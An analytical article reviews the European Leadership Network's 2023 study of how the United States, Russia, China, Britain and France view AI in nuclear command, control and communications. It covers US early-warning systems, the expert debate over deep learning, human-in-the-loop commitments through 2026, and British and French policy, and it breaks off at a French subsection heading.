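# The European Leadership Network's study of how five nuclear-weapon states view AI in nuclear command and control

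## The study, its evidence and the systems it examined

In November 2023 the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based think tank, published a study of how five states view artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. The five states are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France, the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises. Diplomats often call them the P5.

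The study consists of a main report and four country reviews, which are annotated bibliographies of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing. The main report, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), examines how AI in NC3 would affect nuclear decision-making, how advanced models differ from the AI already in these systems, and how needs and perceptions of risk vary among the five states. Saltini also looks for common ground on AI that would support human decisions without replacing them.

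Saltini found that the five states integrate AI in different ways but value it for similar uses. These are situational awareness, early detection of threats, and decision support, meaning systems that process information, predict developments or suggest courses of action. All five stress human oversight of nuclear decisions and accept the principle of a "human in the loop", which requires a person to take part in critical decisions, but she could not tell how far their interpretations of it overlap. She judged large language models too opaque and unreliable for critical functions and called for a moratorium on high-risk models in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

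The US Department of State funded the study through its Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, so one of the five governments studied paid for the work. Matthew Sharp, an official of the same department, was among the presenters at the launch, according to *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023), the Arms Control Association's notice for an event it held jointly with the ELN. The ELN presents the opinions in the report as Saltini's own. She returned to the subject in a policy brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025). The ELN has also joined the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks*, a project to draw up options for AI safety and security in nuclear operations.

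### From missile warning to launch order

The American system is the best example, because the United States publishes more about its NC3 than any other state. It is probably also the most complicated, according to *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Lieutenant General John Shanahan separates the functions of nuclear command and control from NC3, which is the means of carrying them out. The designers of NC3 have two competing aims, to make the weapons always available when the leader calls on them and to prevent anyone from using them otherwise.

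When a missile is launched from another continent, infrared sensors in space detect the heat of its engine, and radar later detects the missile itself. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that early-warning systems already use rule-based AI to identify the launch and calculate its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. The operators must confirm that an attack is under way and determine what kind it is. American policy requires two independent systems to reach the same conclusion, so that a fault in one type of sensor cannot by itself produce a confirmed warning.

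Software also combines the reports. The North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, has a tool called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Before Pathfinder, the data stayed in separate systems and operators could not see all of it, according to Mishra and Reiner. Such systems are faster, but Wehsener and colleagues point out that analysts and policymakers often see only the output, and cannot tell which data produced it or whether an enemy has tampered with the data.

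If the warning still looks real, it goes to the President, who joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. The advisers give the President details of the possible attack and their assessment of it (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Only the President can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, an authority that comes from the constitutional role of Commander in Chief (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024). At this stage, decision-support systems can take the processed sensor data and recommend changes of posture, targets or pre-planned options drawn from simulations. In early 2023 Wehsener and colleagues described American use of AI here as a way to get better information to the human chain of command more quickly, without automating the decision itself. The time from first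 warning to response may range from minutes to a few hours.

The last step is sending the order to the crews and weapons. Parts of that path are still analogue, and replacing them with automated links could speed up transmission. In the related field of missile defence, some interceptors can already launch without a human in the loop. In the nuclear chain, people decide whether to launch, but their information about the attack has already passed through software several times.

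### Rule-based systems and deep learning

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both automated parts of this chain. They used software for the logistics of launch orders and for missile targeting and guidance, and they partly automated early warning so that radar data would reach officials sooner and leave more time to deliberate. Both governments learned the limits of this method from false alarms, and they kept people in place to verify the data and make the final decision. According to Saltini, they generally thought automated command was workable only if an attack had left the human decision-makers physically unable to act.

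The AI of that period, and much of what remains in NC3, consists of rule-based systems, which follow instructions written by people. An engineer might program one to alert the operator whenever a heat source exceeds a given intensity and climbs for a given number of seconds. The same input always gives the same output, and if an alert is false, the engineer can find the condition that triggered it and change it. These systems work well when designers can foresee the inputs, but they struggle in complex or uncertain situations that no rule covers.

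Deep learning works differently. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a non-linear function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A deep network stacks many layers of these neurons. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the correct answer. In image processing, early layers may come to detect edges, and later layers shapes and then whole structures. Large language models are deep networks that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a sequence. The largest have billions of weights. No one writes the rule that such a network applies, and it is hard to work out from the weights.

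Saltini argued that this creates several dangers. If a network warns of an attack, its users cannot check its reasoning before they act. The network may hallucinate, or be confidently wrong, which in early warning could mean mistaking a natural phenomenon for a missile. An attacker may also corrupt its data. Because there have been very few real cases of nuclear escalation, developers would have to train the network on synthetic examples, and its performance would depend on how closely these resembled a real crisis. At a panel discussion in Vienna, summarised in the VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), she also raised the problem of making such systems keep to the goals that people give them.

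She treated some uses as more dangerous than others, since a failure matters less in a network that picks the best route for a message than in one that recommends a response in a crisis. Specialists disagree about the technology. Some hold that it is too unpredictable to use wherever safety is critical, while others expect better prediction and faster data analysis but accept that these come with substantial risks.

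Hand-written rules and deep networks differ most in how easily they can be checked. With written rules, engineers can test a system against its specification and trace a fault to its cause. The distinction is less useful for classifying the systems in service, because conventional machine learning falls between the two. People choose which features of the data matter, and an algorithm learns the pattern from examples. Mishra and Reiner count this among the narrow, single-purpose AI in NC3 and present Pathfinder as a case of machine learning, so learned models had already come close to American early warning when Saltini wrote. She acknowledged that modernised NC3 could include machine learning algorithms "of unknown types".

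She also uses "hallucination" for two different faults. The well-known cases are false statements written by language models. A network that sorts radar tracks would instead fail by putting a track in the wrong class. Engineers can measure how often that happens on test data, but not how often it would happen in a war. The case against deep learning in early warning therefore rests more on scarce data and reasoning that people cannot follow than on chatbots' errors.

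Her technical judgements also date from 2023, when she wrote that research on making deep networks interpretable had achieved little. At the Vienna discussion in March 2024, she accepted that further development might solve some of the current problems and create new ones. In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner still described the AI entering NC3 as narrow in scope, but expected the use of modern machine learning there to grow.

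### How the ELN gathered its evidence

The European Leadership Network's project page, *AI-enabled Decision Making*, lists open-source literature from four countries and insights from two workshops as the project's evidence. Public writing on AI in nuclear systems had focused on the United States, so the ELN began by commissioning literature reviews for the other four countries.

The reviewers had very different amounts of source material. For *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023), both of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), could draw on a growing Chinese-language literature, including work from institutes linked to the armed forces. They quote at least one passage for each proposition they attribute to Chinese experts. For *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command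 and control*, Fayet (2023) had a small pool of sources: official strategies and speeches, studies chiefly from two think tanks, and articles that officers had written during their higher military education. She thought the officers might be better informed than the think tanks. She found no official French document dealing directly with AI in NC3.

Oleg Shakirov reviewed the Russian material, using mainly military journals for early warning and the command of nuclear forces, and mainly international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. The European Leadership Network's summary of his review, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), reports that the two groups of authors only occasionally overlap. For *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), Saltini combined Ministry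 of Defence papers with writing by non-governmental organisations and independent experts. The European Leadership Network accurately describes the reviews as commissioned from a range of non-governmental experts, but Saltini wrote both the five-state comparison and one of the four papers on which it rests.

At a first workshop, the reviewers presented their findings and each country's internal debates. Participants looked for common ground among the five states and a basis for recommendations. Experts from all five states, including analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from the private sector, discussed those results at a second workshop. In two tabletop exercises there, participants explored how a crisis might escalate or subside when one side believed its adversary had put AI into NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Project participants then commented on early drafts of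 the main report.

Saltini does not say how many people took part in either workshop, name them, or break them down by country or profession. She explains the purpose of the exercises but does not describe the scenarios in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Her executive summary mentions "confidential dialogues" among experts from the nuclear-weapon states, which probably means the two workshops, since she describes no other meetings. She reports no programme of interviews with governments.

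Some of this reticence is normal in the field. Wehsener and colleagues, whose study was sponsored by the same State Department bureau, withheld names and affiliations under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it. But they did report interviews, roundtables, two workshops and an exercise, and they stated that senior members of the State Department, the Department of Defense and the White House science office took part. SIPRI's earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, at least listed Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York as the places where the institute met experts. A reader of the ELN study cannot judge whether a remark from the exercises came from a handful of people or from dozens, or whether Russian and Chinese participants spoke as often as Western ones.

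Saltini compiled the United States entry from her own research in open sources rather than from a commissioned review. That is defensible given how much Americans publish, but it means readers have no separate annotated bibliography for the United States, as they do for the other four states. She relies repeatedly on Wehsener and colleagues for American expert opinion, so the State Department bureau that sponsored the study also sponsored a good part of its American evidence.

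### What open sources can show

Public documents and journals are good evidence of what governments are willing to state and what their experts debate. Readers can check them, return to them when a policy changes, and use them to distinguish an official commitment from an academic's proposal. Saltini keeps this distinction in the central table of her report, where she sorts each state's interest in AI by official and expert sources across five areas of use, from early warning to secure communication. The Russian column has no official source in any of the five.

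Many of the official sources she does cite concern defence in general. Her official source for American interest in AI for nuclear weapons delivery and targeting is a general's testimony on AI in warfare at a Senate nomination hearing. For France, she cites a 2019 task-force report on AI in defence, and Fayet notes that its list of military applications leaves out lethal systems. The official Chinese entry on early warning records a wish to improve it, stated in a 2015 defence paper, but does not mention AI. It is reasonable to infer that a state which wants better target detection or data fusion in its conventional forces would want the same for its nuclear forces, but the table does not mark this as an inference.

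Expert writing is also imperfect evidence because specialists in different countries read each other's work. Su and Yuan identify one passage by two Chinese military analysts as following a 2019 article by James Johnson, who writes in English. Chinese and Western authors may list the same benefits and dangers partly because they have read the same work, so it would be a mistake to count each author as independent evidence of a national view.

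Silence is even harder to interpret. Fayet attributes the sparse French record to a small community of specialists, a belief that the technology is immature, and officials who regard AI as a non-subject in nuclear deterrence. None of these would prevent engineers from using it. She suspects, for example, that France certifies its warheads with computer simulations that use AI tools, but she writes "probably" because no document confirms it. Saltini is similarly cautious about the debate on generative AI (which produces text and images) in defence. Governments do not mention nuclear weapons in that debate, but she does not treat this as evidence that they plan such a use or have ruled it out.

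This material cannot show which algorithms run in a classified warning centre, what data trained them, or how much weight an officer on duty gives to their output. The workshops could not provide this information either, because experts without access to the systems can only reason about them, and those with access could not lawfully describe them to foreigners in a tabletop exercise.

Saltini writes in the executive summary that the project "established" how the nuclear-weapon states use AI in NC3 and how they hope to use it, but she is much more careful elsewhere in the report. She notes that official sources offer few details on how the five states envisage advanced AI in their nuclear programmes, that public information on the four states other than the United States is limited, and that there is secrecy about the types of algorithm they intend to integrate. She relies largely on outside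 analysts and indirect hints for China, and states that details of Russia's integration of AI into NC3 are not public. The ELN's web page for the report uses a weaker verb, describing the project as "looking" at how the states use AI.

The study's evidence is better support for the claim that states hope to use AI in NC3 than for the claim that they already use it. Support for the first claim is reasonable where a government has published its aims, most of all in the American case, but elsewhere it rests only on expert opinion. The study can support the second claim only with the rule-based automation of the Cold War and a few later systems that governments or well-placed analysts have described in public. SIPRI (2026) met the same obstacle in a later survey of AI in the nuclear postures and systems of China, India and the United States. Official statements left the three states' positions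 unclear, so SIPRI had to use technical, media and industry reports to compare them.

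## The United States: AI to gain time, with a human decision

The American case for AI in NC3 starts from a shortage of time. An intercontinental missile takes about 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and processing data and passing messages leave less of that time for the decision. Sarah Mineiro, a defence entrepreneur who used to work at the Pentagon, made this argument in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. She wanted software to classify the threat and calculate its flight path so that a person would have longer to think about the response.

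Saltini found the same interest and lists four American reasons for automating more of NC3: to give leaders more time, to improve early warning, to send orders faster and to strengthen "counterforce", the ability to find, track and strike an enemy's nuclear forces. The list comes from a 2023 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research organisation, so it is an expert account of American motives rather than an official one.

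### Official needs and expert proposals

Saltini separates official from expert sources for each use:

| Use | Official sources | Expert sources |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Better tactical warning and attack assessment | Faster and more precise warnings |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Better situational awareness | Analysing intelligence, merging sensor data, spotting anomalies |
| Decision support | More advanced decision-support technology, integrated planning | Better processing of information for human decision-makers |
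| Delivery and targeting | Better targeting | Identifying targets, more reliable delivery systems, more accurate penetration |
| Communication | Protection from cyber-attack, better links | Faster sending of orders |

Three of the five official entries (warning, decision support and communication) come from a single page of the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy. Saltini's summaries of the warning and decision-support passages mention a need for better equipment but not AI. Of the three, only the communication entry includes an official wish to use AI. The surveillance entry comes from the Pentagon's general AI strategy of 2018, and the targeting entry from the general's testimony on AI in warfare.

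The official documents therefore show which parts of NC3 the Pentagon wants to improve, but most of the argument for using AI to improve them comes from experts. Sending orders faster, which is important to the argument about time, appears only in the expert column.

Targeting fits that argument least well. A model that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images makes American strikes on them more likely to succeed, but it does not give a president more time to decide during an attack. A rival that fears losing its launchers also has a reason to fire early. An American official can sincerely say that AI slows down nuclear decisions while another part of the same programme gives an adversary less time.

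### Old equipment as a motive

Much of the interest in AI comes from the age of the command and control system. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 1960s architecture with many analogue parts that the Pentagon is only now converting to digital. Its designers did not have to plan for hypersonic glide vehicles, anti-satellite weapons or a China close to nuclear parity with Russia and the United States. The Pentagon is replacing the delivery systems at the same time. *STRATCOM* (Salem, 2026) reports a speech in which Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, called this a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort.

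Replacing an analogue link or warning centre makes AI a practical question, because engineers have to choose new software anyway and a learned model needs digital data. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, made this connection in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025). According to the passage Hays reproduces, Cotton saw the new digital engineering environment as a chance to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He added that the command needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification.

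Cotton's words suggest that most of the adoption was still to come in March 2025. Two months earlier, Mineiro had told the CSIS audience that AI was already used in almost the whole system, in chip design, signal processing and the analysis of missile-warning data. The two accounts are compatible if Cotton and Mineiro were counting different things as AI. Mineiro used the definition in American law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, and so includes a lot of ordinary warning software.

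Old equipment is a reason to modernise, but not necessarily to use deep learning. Hays points out that converting NC3 to digital equipment also exposes it to attack through computer networks and the electromagnetic spectrum, in ways that analogue equipment did not. He also thinks too many organisations share responsibility for the work, even though Strategic Command formally leads it. A model that passes its own tests could still cause problems when one office's system sends data to another's.

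### The dispute over deep learning

Specialists disagree about deep learning, and Saltini cites mainly American writing on both sides. In the CSIS debate, Mineiro faced Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, on the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in NC3.

Mineiro supported AI across nearly the whole system but opposed automated authority to release weapons. Her best argument is that sensors produce far more data than people can examine in half an hour, and if machines find the patterns in it faster, people can spend more of that time on judgement. This matters for deterrence because an enemy is less likely to attack if it expects the warning to arrive and the order to get through, and a president with more time is under less pressure to launch on a doubtful report. She also wanted AI for war games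 and planning in peacetime, when a bad result can be discarded.

Scharre's best argument starts from a problem Saltini also raised, the lack of wartime data for training or testing a model. A system might work well for years of peace, earn its operators' trust and then fail in the first real crisis, when the inputs no longer resemble its training data. He compared this with self-driving cars, which developers can test on the roads where they will operate, and which have still had fatal accidents while becoming safer. Developers cannot test a nuclear command system in a real nuclear crisis, and they cannot accept fatal accidents while improving it.

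Scharre doubted that keeping a person in the chain would be enough. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Human operators were nominally in control, but they did not understand the automation. He contrasted this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a warning of five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real surprise attack would involve many more, and he knew that the warning satellites were new and might be faulty, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre argued that a model would have lacked this context and done whatever its training led it to do.

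Scharre cited dozens of American nuclear mishaps, including a 2007 case in which the Air Force left six missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them across the country by mistake. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University suggested that such lapses were a reason to give people more automated help. Scharre agreed about simple checks and reminders but objected to systems too complex for their operators to understand, including very complicated rule-based software.

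Mineiro and Scharre disagreed less than the debate's motion implied. Mineiro did not want generative AI to help compose a nuclear response, and she conceded that if AI contributed to a bad decision, investigators could not always trace who was responsible for its inputs. Scharre accepted AI for repeatable tasks that have good data and are the same in peace and war, such as landing an aircraft. In 2024, he and Michael Depp had written that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks, a point War on the Rocks cited when it revisited their article in 2026.

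Mineiro and Scharre disagree about what kind of task missile warning is. Part of it is repeatable. The heat of a rocket engine looks much the same in a test launch as in an attack, so engineers can use real examples to build and test a detector. They have no examples of a mass attack on the United States with decoys, jamming and damaged sensors, when the assessment would matter most. Mineiro's argument is strong for detecting launches, and Scharre's is strong for assessing an attack of that kind. Labels such as "early warning" cover both tasks, which is one reason the dispute is hard to settle in general terms.

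AI may also save less time than promised, because a faster assessment helps only if officers accept it without spending the saved minutes checking it. Scharre warned that a prediction may just add noise if nobody knows whether to trust it. The ELN's tabletop exercises give this some support. Saltini reports that many participants preferred traditional systems to AI, for data analysis as well as early warning. This is limited evidence, from one set of exercises with an unknown number of players, but it suggests that faster software may not produce a faster or calmer decision.

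Scharre also said without qualification that AI cannot adapt to new situations, a claim that has weakened since January 2025 as general-purpose models have become much more capable. His point about testing has not weakened, because even a better model cannot be tested in a real nuclear war. Like Mineiro, supporters of a larger role for AI often still want humans to make launch decisions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but judges that the loss of stability from reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably outweigh the benefits.

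### The promise of a human decision, 2022 to 2026

The Pentagon made its central commitment in the October 2022 posture review, promising to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warning and advice that come before it. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the sentence appears in a paragraph on unintended escalation and was the first such commitment by any of the five states. But the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists two similar, earlier promises, one by Britain in June 2022 and one made jointly by the United States, Britain and France that August.

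The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its rules cover weapons and do not settle how much a president's advisers may rely on a model's assessment of an attack, so it should not be read as a second nuclear commitment. Saltini cites it as an example of American openness about military AI.

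Congress added its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. This is narrower than the Pentagon's promise, because it requires human action in carrying out a decision but does not cover the information the President uses to decide. Hays notes, however, that the section also covers the integrity of nuclear safeguards more widely, including checks that a message comes from the command authorities. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had also agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

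The commitment survived the change of administration in January 2025. That March, General Cotton repeated the 2022 human-in-the-loop sentence to the Senate and said that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. The commitment's status became less clear a year later, when Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that there would be no formal posture review. In remarks reported in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, he praised the declaratory policy of the first Trump term, which predates the human-in-the-loop sentence by four years.

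The administration removed most of the doubt in May 2026. In its national report for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, quoted by the Arms Control Association, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in every case, both for "informing" the President's decisions to start or stop nuclear use and for "executing" them. The report drops the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The new wording could be read as looser, since a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy it, or as broader, since it no longer applies only to critical actions. The continued mention of "informing" suggests that the administration did not mean to weaken the commitment. It has restated the commitment in slightly vaguer words, and Congress's version remains the narrower one. These texts don't show whether the armed forces have kept the commitment inside classified systems.

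Alongside this promise, US policy is to adopt AI faster. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. He ordered the Pentagon to speed up its use of advanced systems while keeping them reliable and controllable, and gave it 90 days to update the autonomy directive so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). The memorandum also calls for faster purchasing of advanced models from several suppliers, as Rocco explains in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Congress had moved in a similar direction with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions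 in the act in *The NDAA* (2026). Many are meant to speed adoption, and others require the Pentagon to write standards for its use of AI.

Strategic Command's language has become more competitive too. Cotton had presented AI as a way to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll predicts that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", though he too wants to preserve human judgement. Saltini feared that a race for that kind of advantage would lead states to install systems before showing that they were reliable.

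The demand for AI in targeting may depend on a review that Colby is leading in place of the formal one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), he wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force before it can be used. If that becomes policy, software for finding and tracking enemy missiles would lose part of its nuclear purpose, but the case for using AI to speed up warning and communication would not change.

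## The United Kingdom and France: human control promised, little said about nuclear uses

When the ELN reviewed British and French writing in 2023, both governments wanted AI for their armed forces and had promised that people would control nuclear weapons. Neither had explained what AI might do between the first sign of an attack and a leader's decision. British ministers refuse as a matter of policy to discuss nuclear command in detail, while French officials mostly doubted that AI mattered to nuclear deterrence yet.

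### Britain: military advantage and lawful use

Most of the official evidence in Saltini's review of Britain comes from two Ministry of Defence documents of June 2022, the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and the policy paper *Ambitious, safe and responsible*. In them, the ministry treats AI as an advantage that Britain must not leave to its adversaries. It expects AI to shorten decision times so much that armed forces will often have to respond at machine speed.

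The uses it lists range from office work to combat, and those closest to NC3 are data analysis and decision support. In 2021, during the Spring Storm exercise in Estonia, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tested a machine-learning engine that processed complex data to speed up planning. Saltini describes this as the first use of AI in a British military operation. The ministry judged that such software could give commanders better information and take over some of the mental work of processing it. The exercise shows what help the ministry wants, but it is a poor guide to how similar software would perform in nuclear warning.

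Saltini also writes that AI is seen as particularly valuable for nuclear-related intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. She cites no document for this, and elsewhere she finds that official papers do not explore AI for nuclear weapons systems. The ministry's interest in AI for surveillance in general is much better documented.

The ministry also says it has a duty to use AI lawfully and ethically. Any AI-enabled capability that Britain uses in armed conflict must satisfy international humanitarian law's four core principles of distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality. The ministry added five ethical principles. Designers must consider a system's effects on people, named individuals must answer for its results, and decision-makers must understand the situation properly. The ministry must also reduce bias and harm, and keep checking that each system works reliably within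 its intended limits. Its usual approach is "human-machine teaming", in which software does the fast analysis and people make the judgements.

These aims can conflict. The ministry admits that engineers may struggle to explain why a system makes its decisions, which makes testing harder, yet it wants to deliver some new algorithms within hours. Saltini concluded that official documents acknowledge the risks but seem to give more weight to gaining an advantage over adversaries.

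A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked the UK government to define autonomous weapons. The government refused in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), because it feared that campaigners would use an official definition as the starting point for a ban. It argued that adversaries would exploit such a ban to hold Britain back while building unsafe systems themselves. But it did promise "context-appropriate" human involvement throughout a system's life, with more autonomy for a fast air-defence system, for example, than for a weapon used in a crowded city. By that logic, nuclear systems should have very tight human control, but the government did not set out what this would require.

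### The concern about adversaries

The ministry expects adversaries to take risks with AI that Britain would reject on legal, ethical or safety grounds. It also expects them to attack British AI by corrupting its training data, tampering with hardware in the supply chain or interfering with communications. Saltini reports these as concerns about defence in general, but all three methods would also work against a warning or communications network that used AI.

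A rival's AI could also cause an unintended crisis. The ministry warned in its strategy that AI-enabled forces might behave unexpectedly because systems interact, an enemy manipulates them or they malfunction, especially if states lower their safety standards to field them sooner. It added that knowing whether a system used AI, and to what degree, might be crucial in a crisis. Other governments have the same reason to want this information about British nuclear forces, but Britain does not provide it.

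### Human political control

Britain's promise on nuclear weapons is a single sentence from 2022, in which the Ministry of Defence undertook that, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", human political control of the weapons would continue at all times. This wording allows AI in the nuclear forces but commits Britain to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons with a political leader, in practice the Prime Minister, who alone can authorise it.

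Britain's promise of political control does not settle how much software may shape what the Prime Minister is told. A model could filter sensor data, estimate the chance that a warning is false or rank the possible responses, and the Prime Minister would still have political control in the ordinary sense. Britain's 2022 joint pledge with the United States and France goes further, because it also covers actions that inform the decision. Saltini found no detailed official analysis or plan for AI in British NC3. She reports that some automation is already under way and that nobody expects full automation of nuclear decisions.

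### British scholars on the nuclear risks

British scholars have filled some of this gap, although Saltini notes that a small group dominates the discussion and that public debate is mostly about autonomous conventional weapons. The group includes the ELN, King's College London and Chatham House. Its most prolific member is James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, who wrote *AI and the Bomb* (2023). He also gave evidence to the Lords committee, where he said nuclear command and control was one of his main interests, according to the UK Parliament's transcript.

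Johnson argued in 2019 that armed forces with AI would gain an advantage on the battlefield even if it made no better decisions than people, partly because it shortens the time needed to decide. In a nuclear crisis, he saw this speed as a danger. AI in early warning could leave leaders less time and speed up each step of escalation, and a government unsure it could protect its arsenal might feel it had to use the weapons or lose them. Mark Fitzpatrick, writing in *Survival* the same year, came closer to the American view that AI gains time. He thought that better information from expert systems and machine learning could give leaders more time to respond and so help them de-escalate.

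Both effects are possible at once. Marina Favaro of King's College London described a similar mix in surveillance, where AI gives a commander a better picture of events when it works and a worse one when an adversary feeds it false data.

The literature Saltini quotes also includes a warning that many copies of an AI system could fail together and keep repeating the error, whereas people usually make mistakes one at a time and seldom repeat them in exactly the same way. This is a strong argument against relying on one model throughout a warning network, because a second copy would not provide an independent check. Specialists in the same literature call learned algorithms too opaque for NC3 and consider rule-based software sufficient for further automation. They still see possible uses for machine learning in protecting networks from cyber-attack and jamming, and in helping planners manage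 forces.

The scholars agree with the ministry that humans should make the final decision. The main difference is that the scholars examine how AI could distort that decision before it reaches the Prime Minister, whereas the ministry's published papers discuss strategic stability only briefly.

### Parliament's questions and the ministry's answers

In December 2023 the Lords committee recommended that the government lead international efforts to prohibit AI in NC3, which went well beyond British policy. The scope of a ban would also have been difficult to define, because the ministry defines AI as technologies that let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. A ban based on that definition might cover rule-based warning software as well as deep learning.

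The UK Government's reply in February 2024 repeated the promise of human political control and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar one. It did not say whether it accepted a ban, although it rejected the committee's definition of autonomous weapons in the same document. Ministers may have wanted to keep their options open, or they may have been following the usual rules of nuclear secrecy.

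A year later Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked what work was being done to integrate AI into NC3, who was doing it, and whether the government had commissioned research on high-risk uses. He told The Canary, a British news site, that Saltini's February 2025 policy brief for the ELN had inspired the question. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, answered in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that the government had a long-standing policy of not discussing nuclear command and control in detail. He said research on the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way, but not who was doing it or whether it covered NC3.

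Luke Pollard, another defence minister, gave a further written answer in May 2025, also published as the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He wrote that routine nuclear operations followed the highest standards and controls, repeated the promise of human political control and declined to comment further. In early 2026 an MP asked about safeguards for AI in the continuous at-sea deterrent, which keeps a nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at all times. Pollard's reply of 2 March, in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), was almost identical. Ministers had still not said whether or how Britain uses AI in NC3.

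Some of this silence applies to military AI in general. In the Ministry of Defence's *Electronic Warfare* (2026), Pollard said that the ministry does not routinely give details of AI projects. But a few days earlier he had discussed targeting in general terms, telling Parliament that AI could make information processing faster, more accurate and more consistent at several stages of the targeting cycle (Ministry of Defence, 2026). Ministers have given no comparable account of AI's possible role in early warning or in advice to the Prime Minister during a nuclear crisis.

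The UK's wider military AI policy still combines ambition with legal limits. In April 2026, Pollard wrote in the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces* (2026) that the ministry buys and deploys AI in line with its legal obligations and published ethical principles. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that by October the new government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI".

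### France: military AI without a nuclear chapter

French defence documents make a similar case for military AI. Fayet quotes a 2019 speech in which Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, called AI an "indispensable strategic technology" for keeping France's operational superiority. In 2018, the centre that writes joint doctrine for the French armed forces warned that France would fall badly behind if its adversaries adopted AI and it did not. In a later paper on command, the centre expected that by 2040 new tools would automate selected parts of decision-making and shorten the decision cycle.

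In the process the documents describe, software would suggest options in order of priority and a commander would choose among them. France also refuses to develop lethal weapons that act entirely outside human control. Fayet adds that none of the autonomous systems under development would carry nuclear weapons or have a primary role in deterrence, although some might support it. For example, drones could accompany the nuclear bombers, and unmanned underwater vehicles could clear the route that missile submarines take out of Brest.

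These documents leave out AI in NC3 partly because the President and the President's personal chief of staff are responsible for nuclear strategy, and the doctrine centre has no direct link to the nuclear staff. The centre's papers would probably leave out nuclear command whatever France was doing there, so the omission is weak evidence that the nuclear forces do not use AI.

### Being able to operate without AI

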